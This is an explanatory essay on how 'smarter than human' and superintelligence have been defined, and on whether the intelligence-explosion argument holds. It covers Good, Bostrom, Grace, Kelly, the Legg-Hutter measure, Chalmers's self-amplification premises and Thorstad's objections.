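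One of Felten's readers argued that all such numbers are arbitrary, since chess results only rank players. Felten conceded this was arguably right for chess, but said many other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of pictures a program labels wrongly.

Invention also has a fairly natural measure, the time it takes. A machine is twice as good as people at inventing if it reaches the same inventions in half the time. This scale has a real zero, and it measures what is supposed to speed up in the singularity argument. But it gives a single number only if the machine's speed advantage is the same for every kind of invention. There would be no such number for a machine that found minor improvements in half the time but never had a major idea.

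## The ultraintelligent machine: better than people at everything

Calculators and chess engines each have only one skill, and neither can invent. A machine that was better than people at everything would also be better at inventing, so nobody would need to work out which abilities invention depends on. The two best-known definitions of a machine smarter than people, by Good and by Nick Bostrom, both take this approach.

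### What the definitions include

Good's ultraintelligent machine must far outdo "any man however clever" at all intellectual activities. Bostrom's term is superintelligence, which he has defined in several ways. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. In his 2014 book, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). According to Wilks (2019), Bostrom conceded that a looser version, requiring superiority only across "many very general cognitive domains", was vague.

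Good's "all" includes designing machines, so an ultraintelligent machine is better at that than people are. Bostrom (2009) similarly argues in the short essay *Superintelligence* that superintelligence would be the last invention people need to make because "by definition, it would be much better at inventing than we are". The looser wordings don't guarantee this. A machine that beat people at everything except chip design and AI research might still be ahead in "virtually all" domains, but it would be no use for building its successor.

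Even with "all", Good's definition makes only the step to machine design valid. Similarly, if a champion is someone who wins every match, then any champion will win on Saturday, but it doesn't follow that there are any champions. The argument therefore depends entirely on the reach test, which is whether people can build such a machine.

Surpassing "any man" is also different from surpassing people working together. Bostrom noted in 1998 that about 400 engineers were needed to produce a new chip. A machine could surpass each of the 400 and still design a worse chip than all of them together. To improve on the best that people can do, it would have to outperform the team. Running 400 copies of the machine might be enough, if that were affordable.

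The definition also covers only what the machine can do. A machine that could design a better one might not do so, or might not do so for us. Good's famous line about the last invention ends with a condition that people often leave out, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In other respects the definition is too strict. Good's machine has to surpass people at poetry, diplomacy and telling jokes, none of which is needed to design a processor. The argument works if a machine is better than people at designing machines, even if it is worse at other things. Read strictly, the definition would exclude a machine that had already started an intelligence explosion if people were still better than it at one thing.

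Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies and even the scientific community, which is the best inventor there is. He wrote that they don't count because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That may be a good reason not to call it an intellect, but it doesn't affect how fast technology advances.

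### Why matching people would mean far surpassing them

Grace (2015) explains in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that a machine's skills develop at different rates. By the time the slowest reaches human level, the others will have passed it, some of them long before. A machine that at least matched people at every skill would therefore be what we would normally call extremely superhuman. This makes it misleading to imagine, as people often do, that machines will reach human level first and pass it later.

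Katja Grace's example is arithmetic, and chess is another. If the machine included today's best chess engine, it would beat any human player, even if it were only as good as people at inventing. To bring it down to human level, its builders would have to remove abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Susan Schneider, who similarly argues that chatbots' best skills would have to be "dumbed down" to fit a strictly human standard.

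This affects when we should expect technology to accelerate. Suppose there are ten skills, machines overtake people at one of them every two years, and inventing is the sixth. Machines become better inventors than people in year 12 but don't meet Good's definition until year 20. Anyone who expected the acceleration to begin only when a machine met that definition would be eight years late. AI Impacts (2014), a page on the meanings of "human-level AI", also warns that predictions about human-level machines may come true before any machine strictly qualifies as human-level.

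The delay could be much shorter if inventing depends on most of the other skills. An inventor has to read, calculate, plan, and judge what people want, so inventing may well be among the last skills that machines acquire. But it would be surprising if inventing needed all the other skills.

One could instead call a machine human-level when its strengths make up for its weaknesses, but AI Impacts finds this standard hard to define usefully. If the test is what an employer would pay, a microscope might count as superhuman, since a laboratory may value it more than an additional employee.

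### Which people the machine has to beat

The average person is a low baseline for inventing, because most people never invent anything that others use. A machine could easily beat that baseline without advancing technology. Tests that compare a machine with the general population have the same problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, though such scores may reveal much less about a machine's wider abilities than about a person's.

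Good compares the machine with the best human expert, and Bostrom did roughly the same in 1998. One machine slightly better than the best chip designer would add about as much to the industry as hiring one more excellent designer. An intelligence explosion would require many copies of the machine, or a machine far better or faster than the expert.

Bostrom's 2014 book also describes a later point, at which a machine matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Surpassing humanity's combined ability to invent would be enough for the argument, because the number of inventions would at least double if people carried on as before and the machine's inventions did not duplicate theirs. But the argument could apply long before then. A machine with a tenth of humanity's inventive output would already raise the total by 10%, and it might help to build one with a fifth.

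The comparison also depends on which tools the person may use. A person with a computer is harder to beat than a person without one, as Vinge's remark about PhDs with workstations suggests. But if the tools may include the machine itself, no machine can win, because the person can always copy its answers. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' paper, parodies this kind of reasoning with seven proofs that machines can never be larger than people. One is that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together.

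To avoid this, one has to assume that people have only the tools they had before the machine arrived. The most useful comparison for the singularity argument is then between the pace of technological progress with the machine and the pace without it.

### What the machine costs

Grace adds a condition about cost, which Good's definition leaves out. "Human-level AI" can mean a machine that does what a person does, however much it costs, or one that does it at the same cost as a person. The first might arrive years before the second, and Grace thinks it should be much less exciting economically. AI Impacts considers the second the relevant one for an intelligence explosion that comes from ordinary, legitimate AI development.

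AI Impacts mentions a hypothetical machine that costs $10 billion a year to run. Suppose it is as good as one excellent engineer, who costs $500,000 a year. Running the machine for a year would cost as much as employing 20,000 such engineers. A company that wanted better chips would hire the engineers, and the machine would hardly affect how fast chips improved. If its running cost halved every two years, it would take about 29 years to become as cheap as the engineer. After that, each halving would double the number of machines the company could run on the same budget.

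In practice the gap may be smaller. AI Impacts observed that few applications of AI cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short wait, although some do cost more and an early machine might also be slow. The cost also doesn't have to fall to the level of a human salary. There may not be 20,000 more excellent engineers to hire, so a company might pay well above that for a machine.

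Surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The cost condition excludes the $10 billion engineer, but requiring machines to be better at "every task" is still stricter than the argument needs.

The comparison with salaries works only if engineers could do the same job. If the $10 billion machine could make discoveries that no number of engineers would make, it might be worth the price. So it matters whether a machine is qualitatively better than people or just does the same things faster.

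### Whether faster counts as smarter

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge calls a mind weakly superhuman if it only thinks faster than ours. To show how little this might mean, he asks whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living." The implied answer is no, unless someone also rewired the dog's mind.

Speed multiplies what a mind can already do, so a dog that thinks a thousand times faster still invents nothing. At that speed, a good engineer can fit a thousand years of thought into one year, which could speed up technology enormously. Being faster than people therefore passes the consequence test only for a machine that can already invent. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about this weak kind, and that the strong kind would be profoundly different, though hard to describe. In a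 passage on organism.earth, Good guesses that a computer's pulses might become a million times faster than the brain's, but thinks that an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", doing a huge number of things at once.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading group notes, summarises the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work they can divide up. A quality superintelligence does things people cannot do in practice, just as people do things other animals cannot. In the notes' analogy, a better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

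The collective form can include organisations, which Bostrom had excluded in 1998, but today's organisations still don't qualify because, as Leo and Pablo say in *Collective superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry, the whole must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system. In *Quality superintelligence*, they say that the quality form must be at least as fast as a typical human mind, which rules out a brilliant but slower mind.

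These forms would affect technology differently. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner. Groups also lose time communicating, but they can combine different knowledge and approaches.

Readers of the notes argued about how much science gains from having more people. One said there may be a thousand times as many trained composers as in Mozart's day, but there are not a thousand Mozarts, and blamed a similar pattern in science on poor organisation. Another, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought the problems themselves had become harder. The first graphene experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, needed little more than a sheet on a base with a few wires attached. Some years later, a publishable experiment required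 making a perfectly smooth sandwich of graphene and boron nitride, wiring it up, and then destroying the base underneath. If the second reader is right, a larger collective would not escape the slowdown just by organising itself better.

Bostrom argues that the differences between the three forms would not matter much in the end, because each could eventually build the others. He describes them as having different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach". If so, any of the three would be enough for Good's argument. But this assumes that the machine can already do research, and neither a fast dog nor a large pack of dogs could build the other forms, because dogs can't do research.

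Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, examines how a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, differs from an intelligence explosion. Hutter imagines a society of software people living in a simulated world:

- If both the people and their world run faster, they notice nothing, except that the world outside seems to slow down. Outsiders see them live faster and faster, but nobody has become any cleverer.
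- If only the people run faster, they have longer to think about each thing they observe, so they make better decisions. But they also get less information for each hour of thought, and there may be a limit to how much thinking can make up for that.
- If only their world runs faster, they have more information for each decision and less time to consider it.

In the second case, speed looks like intelligence, and Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear line between the two.

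A speed explosion could cause a technological singularity without an intelligence explosion. A sped-up society might produce a century's worth of inventions in one year without anyone in it becoming smarter, and the number of inventions arriving each year is what matters to people outside it.

But this would work only for inventions the society could develop inside its simulation. Inventing a better battery requires testing real materials, which do not speed up, so the inventors are in the second case. To an engineer who thinks a thousand times faster than normal, a one-week experiment feels like about 19 years.

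### Kelly's objection

All these definitions assume that one can rank minds by intelligence. But the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Calculators beat people at arithmetic, and search engines beat them at memory. Kelly finds no scientific evidence for a single scale that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent.

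Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more exact version. To rank minds, one would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each counts, score every mind on every task and combine the scores. Someone else could make equally reasonable choices and get a very different ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

This is a good objection to many uses of "smarter than human", but it doesn't apply to Good's definition. A machine that is ahead of people on every dimension comes out ahead overall whatever the weights, as long as none is negative and they are not all zero. Its overall lead is the sum of its leads in each skill, multiplied by their weights, and no term in that sum is negative and at least one is positive. The scale used for each skill doesn't matter either, because changing it never changes who is ahead. The parody by Garfinkel and colleagues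 relies on the same logic. One of its "proofs" is that largeness is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume or something more complicated, but a cargo ship is larger than a person by any of these measures.

The reply fails for machines that are better than people at some things but not others. Garfinkel and colleagues mention lamp posts, which exceed people in only some dimensions. The table gives made-up scores for a person and three machines.

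| | Person | Ahead at everything | Ahead except at inventing | Ahead only at inventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Conversation | 10 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Inventing | 10 | 11 | 2 | 20 |
| Average with equal weights | 10 | 41 | 38 | 7.3 |
| Average if inventing counts for 90% | 10 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 18.1 |

The first machine beats the person on both averages. Each of the other two wins on one average and loses on the other, so whether it is "smarter than human" depends on the weights, as Kelly says. But the singularity argument does not need a fair overall ranking. The machine in the last column would do the most for technology, even though it looks less intelligent than a person when the weights are equal.

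The same problem affects definitions that allow a few exceptions. Suppose people score 10 on each of 100 skills, and a machine scores 20 on 99 of them and zero on the last. The machine's overall score is still higher unless the last skill counts for at least half of the total. No single skill would count for that much in most discussions of intelligence, but inventing might in an argument about the pace of invention.

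Kelly also doubts that anyone could build a machine that meets Good's definition by being better than people at everything. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will do many things fairly well but none as well as a specialist. This objection is weaker if the machine can use different parts for different tasks. A general program can pass chess positions to a chess engine and sums to a calculator, and the combination is then as good as each specialist at its own task.

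Kelly's essay even makes the distinction that Good's argument depends on. Its long list of possible minds includes one that can imagine a greater mind but not make it, one that can make a greater mind that can't make a still greater one, and one that can make a greater mind that can. Only the third keeps an intelligence explosion going, and Kelly's description doesn't require it to be better than people at conversation.

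Another of Kelly's objections would apply even if everyone agreed on a ranking. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." No machine could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary experiments have not been done. A machine could be better than people at every intellectual activity and still have to wait for cells to age during those experiments.

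### A single score for intelligence

Two researchers tried to do what Kelly considers impossible. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula that gives any agent, human or machine, a single number:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The letter μ (mu) stands for an environment, which could be any game, puzzle or problem that responds to those actions. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time.

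E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

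The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that produces the same four numbers and then 58. An intelligent agent would bet on 10, so the measure should on average reward agents that make such bets.

The table shows the scores of three invented agents, calculated as if there were only four environments. The program lengths are much too short to be realistic.

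| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Simple learner | Chess engine | Inventing machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Engine design | 20 | 0.00000095 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score (Υ) | | | 0.275 | 0.001 | 0.250 |

The simple learner scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.8 = 0.275. The chess engine scores almost nothing for perfect chess, which agrees with Legg and Hutter, who rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program because it can't do anything else. But the simple learner also beats the inventing machine, because a small advantage in a guessing game adds more to the score than all the inventing machine's knowledge of engines.

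The ranking also depends on the programming language. K is the length of a program for a chosen "reference machine", a simple general-purpose computer. Suppose the rules of chess are built into the reference machine, so that chess takes 1 bit and each of the other environments takes one bit more than before. The chess engine now scores 0.5, the inventing machine 0.375 and the simple learner 0.138. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter later wrote with Leike, concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". The formula therefore still has the problem of arbitrary weights.

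Others object to favouring simple environments at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to favour the simple ones. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

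A high score is therefore weak evidence that a machine can invent. Legg and Hutter would reply that the measure includes creativity as far as it affects performance, and that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. This is partly right, because the toy table has only one complex environment, while the real measure has infinitely many, and a general talent for invention might help in many of them. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the best expected result, including inventing things when that would help most. But no computer can run AIXI, and for any machine that people could build, the score doesn't separate skill at inventing from skill at simpler things.

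The score also ignores the resources the machine uses. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out because we don't normally judge intelligence by it. A rat that could think like a person would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. In their framework, the agent and the environment take turns, so an agent could think for a million years before each move and still get an excellent score, even though it would be no help to an engineer.

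Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on the scale. They suggested that people might not be far above some learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. Without a human score, researchers cannot use the measure to tell when a machine has become smarter than people.

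The scale also has a maximum, which Hutter discusses in the 2012 paper. No agent can score above 1 or do better than AIXI, so taken at face value the measure rules out an intelligence explosion. Hutter doesn't think this settles the matter, because in a society of agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead in the score might determine which ones survive or transform the world. In the toy table, going from knowing nothing about engines to designing them perfectly adds less than a millionth of a point.

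## Chalmers's proposal: a capacity that can increase itself

A single score for intelligence makes sense only if there is one thing to score, which the economist Robin Hanson doubted. In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagined somebody discovering the basics of a theory of betterness. The discoverer could use it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at improving the theory. After several rounds of this, they might own or conquer the world.

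This sounds silly because there is little reason to expect a theory of betterness. Whatever makes one joke better than another has nothing to do with what makes one weapon better than another. Hanson argued that people who predict an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in nearly the same way, to mean whatever is good in a mind. An intelligent thing has many useful abilities. Making it broadly smarter means improving a wide range of them, and there is generally no quick way to do that. (Hanson allowed for one exception. If a drug has dulled all of somebody's abilities, they may all recover together when it wears off.)

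On this view, a machine that is "smarter than human" is good at many things, but we can't infer from this how fast it will get better. One commenter thought it unfair to compare intelligence with betterness, because a single small set of mechanisms might produce every kind of intelligent behaviour, while no such set produces every kind of betterness. That may be true, but it is a claim about how minds work and needs its own evidence.

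Hanson's post disputed the idea that one machine could suddenly improve so much that it took over the world. He did not deny that technology could accelerate, and has since written that an economy dominated by AI might double every few months.

### Arguing without the word "intelligence"

A year before Hanson's post, Chalmers had already worked out a version of the singularity argument that does not mention intelligence. It uses two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that can increase itself, such as skill at programming might be. H is a capacity that we care about, such as skill at science. The argument also needs a third quantity, G′ (read "G prime"), which measures how good a system is at *making* things that have G:

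- G(x) is the amount of G that the system x has.
- G′(x) is the highest G of any system that x is able to create.

Suppose human programmers rate 100 and the best programming machine they can build rates 110. Then G(people) is 100 and G′(people) is 110.

Chalmers then defines two ways in which one quantity can follow another. G *strictly tracks* H if any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in H. In symbols, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

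H(a) / H(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. The definition doesn't limit how high that level of G can be.

The argument has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us. This means that we can create a system with more G than we have, and that G strictly tracks G′ in the systems that descend from us, each with more G than its maker.
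2. G loosely tracks H in those systems.

The conclusion is that, unless something stops people or machines from using their abilities, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels. With the programmers' ratings, the derivation goes like this:

1. People, who rate 100, build the machine that rates 110. It has 1.1 times as much G as they do.
2. By strict tracking, it must also have at least 1.1 times as much G′. The best that people could build was 110, so the machine can build one that rates at least 121.
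3. The new machine again has at least 1.1 times as much G as its maker, so it can build one that rates at least 133. After n generations, the rating is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, which eventually passes any number.
4. By loose tracking, H eventually passes any level too.

When G is intelligence, Chalmers calls the assumption behind step 2 the proportionality thesis, and he considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis depends on the choice of scale, as the growth of chess ratings does, and Chalmers asks for a measure that roughly fits our intuitive judgments.

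Together, the two premises cover the four tests. It must be possible to rank people and machines on G (comparison). People must be able to build a machine that exceeds them on G (reach), and that machine must be proportionately better at building the next (feedback). If H is an ability that produces new technology, the second premise also covers consequence.

### Programming ability and scientific ability

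Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for G. It seems reasonable that people could write a program that programs better than they do, and that this program could write a better one. For H, Chalmers mentions "some specific reasoning ability", and later considers the capacity to do science, wage war, make peace and be happy. Most of these capacities do not amplify themselves. Being happy, for example, does not make a machine good at making happier machines. These capacities would explode only if they rose along with one that does amplify itself.

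Science is a more promising H than happiness, but loose tracking is a weak condition. Suppose scientific ability increased a hundredfold whenever programming ability increased a thousandfold. If programming ability grew 10% a generation, that would take 73 generations. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in programming ability only added as much scientific ability as people have today. Programming would still loosely track science, so the second premise would still be true, but a hundredfold increase in scientific ability would take about 2,400 generations. The argument leaves open which case is closer to the truth, though the difference matters to anyone waiting for faster science.

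Chalmers points out that the machine with high G need not have H itself, as long as it can create something that does. An excellent programming machine might be bad at chemistry but able to write a program that is good at it. That program could be an offshoot that plays no part in building the next programming machine. This makes the link between G and H easier to believe, because designing a scientist is closer to programming than doing science is.

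### Trying the argument on arithmetic and teaching

If G is skill at arithmetic, the first half of premise 1 is true, because a person who does one sum in ten seconds can build a machine that does a thousand a second, which is 10,000 times as fast. The second half is false, because strict tracking would require this machine to be able to build a calculator at least 10,000 times as good as the best that people can build, and a calculator can't build anything. The improvements therefore stop after one step. Arithmetic can help science, as it did with weather forecasting, but without premise 1 there is no continued growth in G for science to track.

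A common objection to the singularity argument concerns the difference between G and G′. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), thinks the argument confuses intelligence at a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. His example is Chalmers's remark that if machine learning produces a human-level AI, people will probably soon be able to improve the learning method. The objection is right about calculators, and about anyone who infers "better at improving" from "better at the task" without a reason. But Chalmers's two-capacity version distinguishes the two abilities and makes the connection between them an explicit premise. Roman Yampolskiy, replying to Walsh in the same paper, likewise answers that Chalmers's proof assumes the proportionality thesis.

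Teaching is a harder case, because teachers do make other teachers. In a 2012 reply to commentaries on the original article, Chalmers recalls a teacher in an audience at Berkeley who saw that Good's argument could be rewritten to be about teaching. In that version, a superteacher is someone we teach to be a better teacher than any who exists now. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

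Chalmers suggests that both halves of premise 1 may fail for teaching. It is not clear that existing methods could produce a superteacher. And a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, especially as the pupils approach the limits of the human brain. For an explosion, a capacity must apply to itself, as teaching does and arithmetic does not, and the gains must also carry over from one generation to the next. Someone who believes in an explosion of programming ability therefore has to explain why programs are different from pupils. One difference is that a programmer can change any part of a program, whereas a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain.

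### Forty-nine generations, or never

If every generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold increase in G takes 49 generations. In general, it takes log 100 / log δ generations, rounded up, where δ is the ratio of each generation's G to that of the generation before. That is 463 generations if δ is 1.01 and 7 if δ is 2.

The outcome is very different if the gains shrink. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is then

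1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

As in the earlier example of halving gains, the machines keep improving but never pass a ceiling, here about 21% above people. Strict tracking fails from the first machine onward. The first machine has 1.1 times as much G as people, so it should be able to build one that rates 121, but the best it can build rates 115.5.

Shrinking gains do not always lead to such a ceiling. Ord shows that if the amount added in round n is proportional to 1/n, the total grows without limit, because these fractions shrink too slowly to add up to a finite number. The last column of the table, where the human level is 1, applies this to percentage gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on.

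| Generation | Gains stay at 10% | Gains halve each time | Gains of 10%, divided by the generation's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

The machines in the last column would also reach a hundredfold increase, but only after about 60 billion billion generations. For practical purposes, this growth has stopped, even though it has no mathematical limit.

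The proportionality thesis is also stricter than the argument requires. If the first gain were 10% and every later one 5%, strict proportionality would fail at the start, yet G would still increase a hundredfold in 94 generations. The argument requires only that the gains do not shrink too much before the machines are far ahead of people. Chalmers accepts a weaker version along these lines, in which the thesis holds only for a certain type of system and a limited number of generations.

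Neither premise refers to time. If each generation took a year, 10% gains would produce exponential growth, with G doubling about every seven years and the hundredfold increase taking 49 years. The percentage gained each year rises only if the generations get shorter or the gains get bigger, and strict tracking guarantees neither. To fill this gap, Chalmers separately assumes that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains. This makes the first machine-led generations quicker than the human-led one. But for each generation to be quicker than the one before, the hardware would have to keep improving as well.

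### What could go wrong

Chalmers sums up the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and groups the obstacles in the same way.

Structural obstacles could prevent G from amplifying itself. People might already be near the upper limit of G, they might be unable to build anything better than themselves, or the returns might diminish, for example if each gain were half the previous one. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit, and he thinks our ability to program makes it likely that we can build something better than ourselves. Diminishing returns worry him more. His main evidence against them is that small differences between designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

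A process that improves a design by small steps can also get stuck at a point where every small step makes it worse. Chalmers replies that designers can spot a promising design more than a small step away and go straight to it. Even if returns diminished, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

If there is a correlation obstacle, G still grows, but its growth is uninteresting. For example, programs might keep getting better at writing programs without getting any better at science.

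A manifestation obstacle is something that keeps a system from creating a better one even though it could. War might interrupt the work, or energy or money might run out. People might decide to forbid it, or the machines might see no advantage in building their successors. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely reason a singularity would not happen. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might prevent one, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then create one first.

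Some obstacles don't fit clearly into one group. If a machine has a brilliant chip design but no factory, one could say that it lacks the capacity to create a better machine, or that it has the capacity but lacks the circumstances to use it. Chalmers admits that this line is blurry and says it matters little for his purposes. It matters more for a forecast, because his conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", his term for whatever stops a system from using its capacities. If every missing factory counts as a defeater, the conclusion could be true even if technology advanced no faster than before.

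### The replies of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the article, and Chalmers answered them in a single reply. Three of the exchanges bear on what "smarter" has to mean.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by people would be so human-centred that it would distort what it was meant to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter. This seems right. If machines became a thousand times better at what humans call science, that would matter to us even if another species might define science differently. But a measure can capture a capacity we care about even if that capacity can't increase itself, so the reply establishes only H.

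Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that if each increase is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument rules this out by definition, because a machine counts as the next in the series only if it surpasses its maker by at least a fixed amount. That answers the formal objection but not the worry behind it, since the definition does not guarantee that there will be a next machine. Chalmers grants that one can question whether there will be, and says that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on that thesis.

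Chalmers also argues that even if machines could not become much cleverer than the cleverest people, they could be faster and more numerous. He asks us to imagine a system that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, though not quite as far as we are beyond mice. Like Hutter's sped-up society, such a system could speed up technology even if the proportionality thesis about intelligence were false.

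In his contribution, unlike in his blog post, Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because intelligence was already growing. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture was developing too. Given enough time, these would also produce something far beyond present-day people. Chalmers replied that Hanson had left out the timing. At three points a decade, scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, which is impressive but far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a person. Cultural development may have produced a gap that large, but it took about 100,000 years, and Chalmers saw no argument that it would now do the same in a few centuries.

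Hanson's complaint shows that growth alone does not make a singularity. Human culture is arguably already a self-amplifying capacity, which is close to Chollet's point about shared tools. The machines would have to add faster growth, and the two premises don't specify a rate.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that machines might approach the human level. He rejects the idea that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

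Thorstad first argues that such growth would be unusual. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years. Many believers in a singularity expect even faster growth. In one model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth that looks like this often slows. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it became infinite by 2026. The United Nations has instead projected that it will level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concludes that claims of sustained explosive growth need very strong evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

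Good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. The research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from who is working on them.

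He adds that a single bottleneck can delay everything, as the bottleneck formula implies. Improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

There are also physical limits. The transistors in the best chips were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes the chips hard to cool.

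Finally, more computing power has not brought proportionally more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that chess and weather forecasting improved steadily, not exponentially.

These reasons affect Chalmers's argument differently. Physical limits stop G from growing forever, but Chalmers needs it to grow only until machines are far beyond people. A bottleneck slows growth, and might make the generations very long while leaving the premises true. The scarcity of ideas and the weak link between computing power and intelligence threaten strict tracking itself, and each depends on the other.

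The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a roughly three-million-fold increase. By the end, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start. If the chips had been doing the designing, and their skill at it had risen in proportion to their transistors, they would have supplied three million times the effort when 18 times was enough. Progress would have sped up enormously even though new ideas were getting harder to find. If their skill had risen only as the fifth root of the number of transistors, it would still have gone up about 20-fold, just enough to keep pace. Harder problems therefore rule out an explosion only if better machines are not much better designers, which Thorstad's last reason is meant to show. Researchers would have to measure how the returns to AI research compare with its growing difficulty.

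Thorstad also examines Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which is mainly the remark about Turing. He objects that the remark concerns a single moment at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it gives little evidence about whether high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

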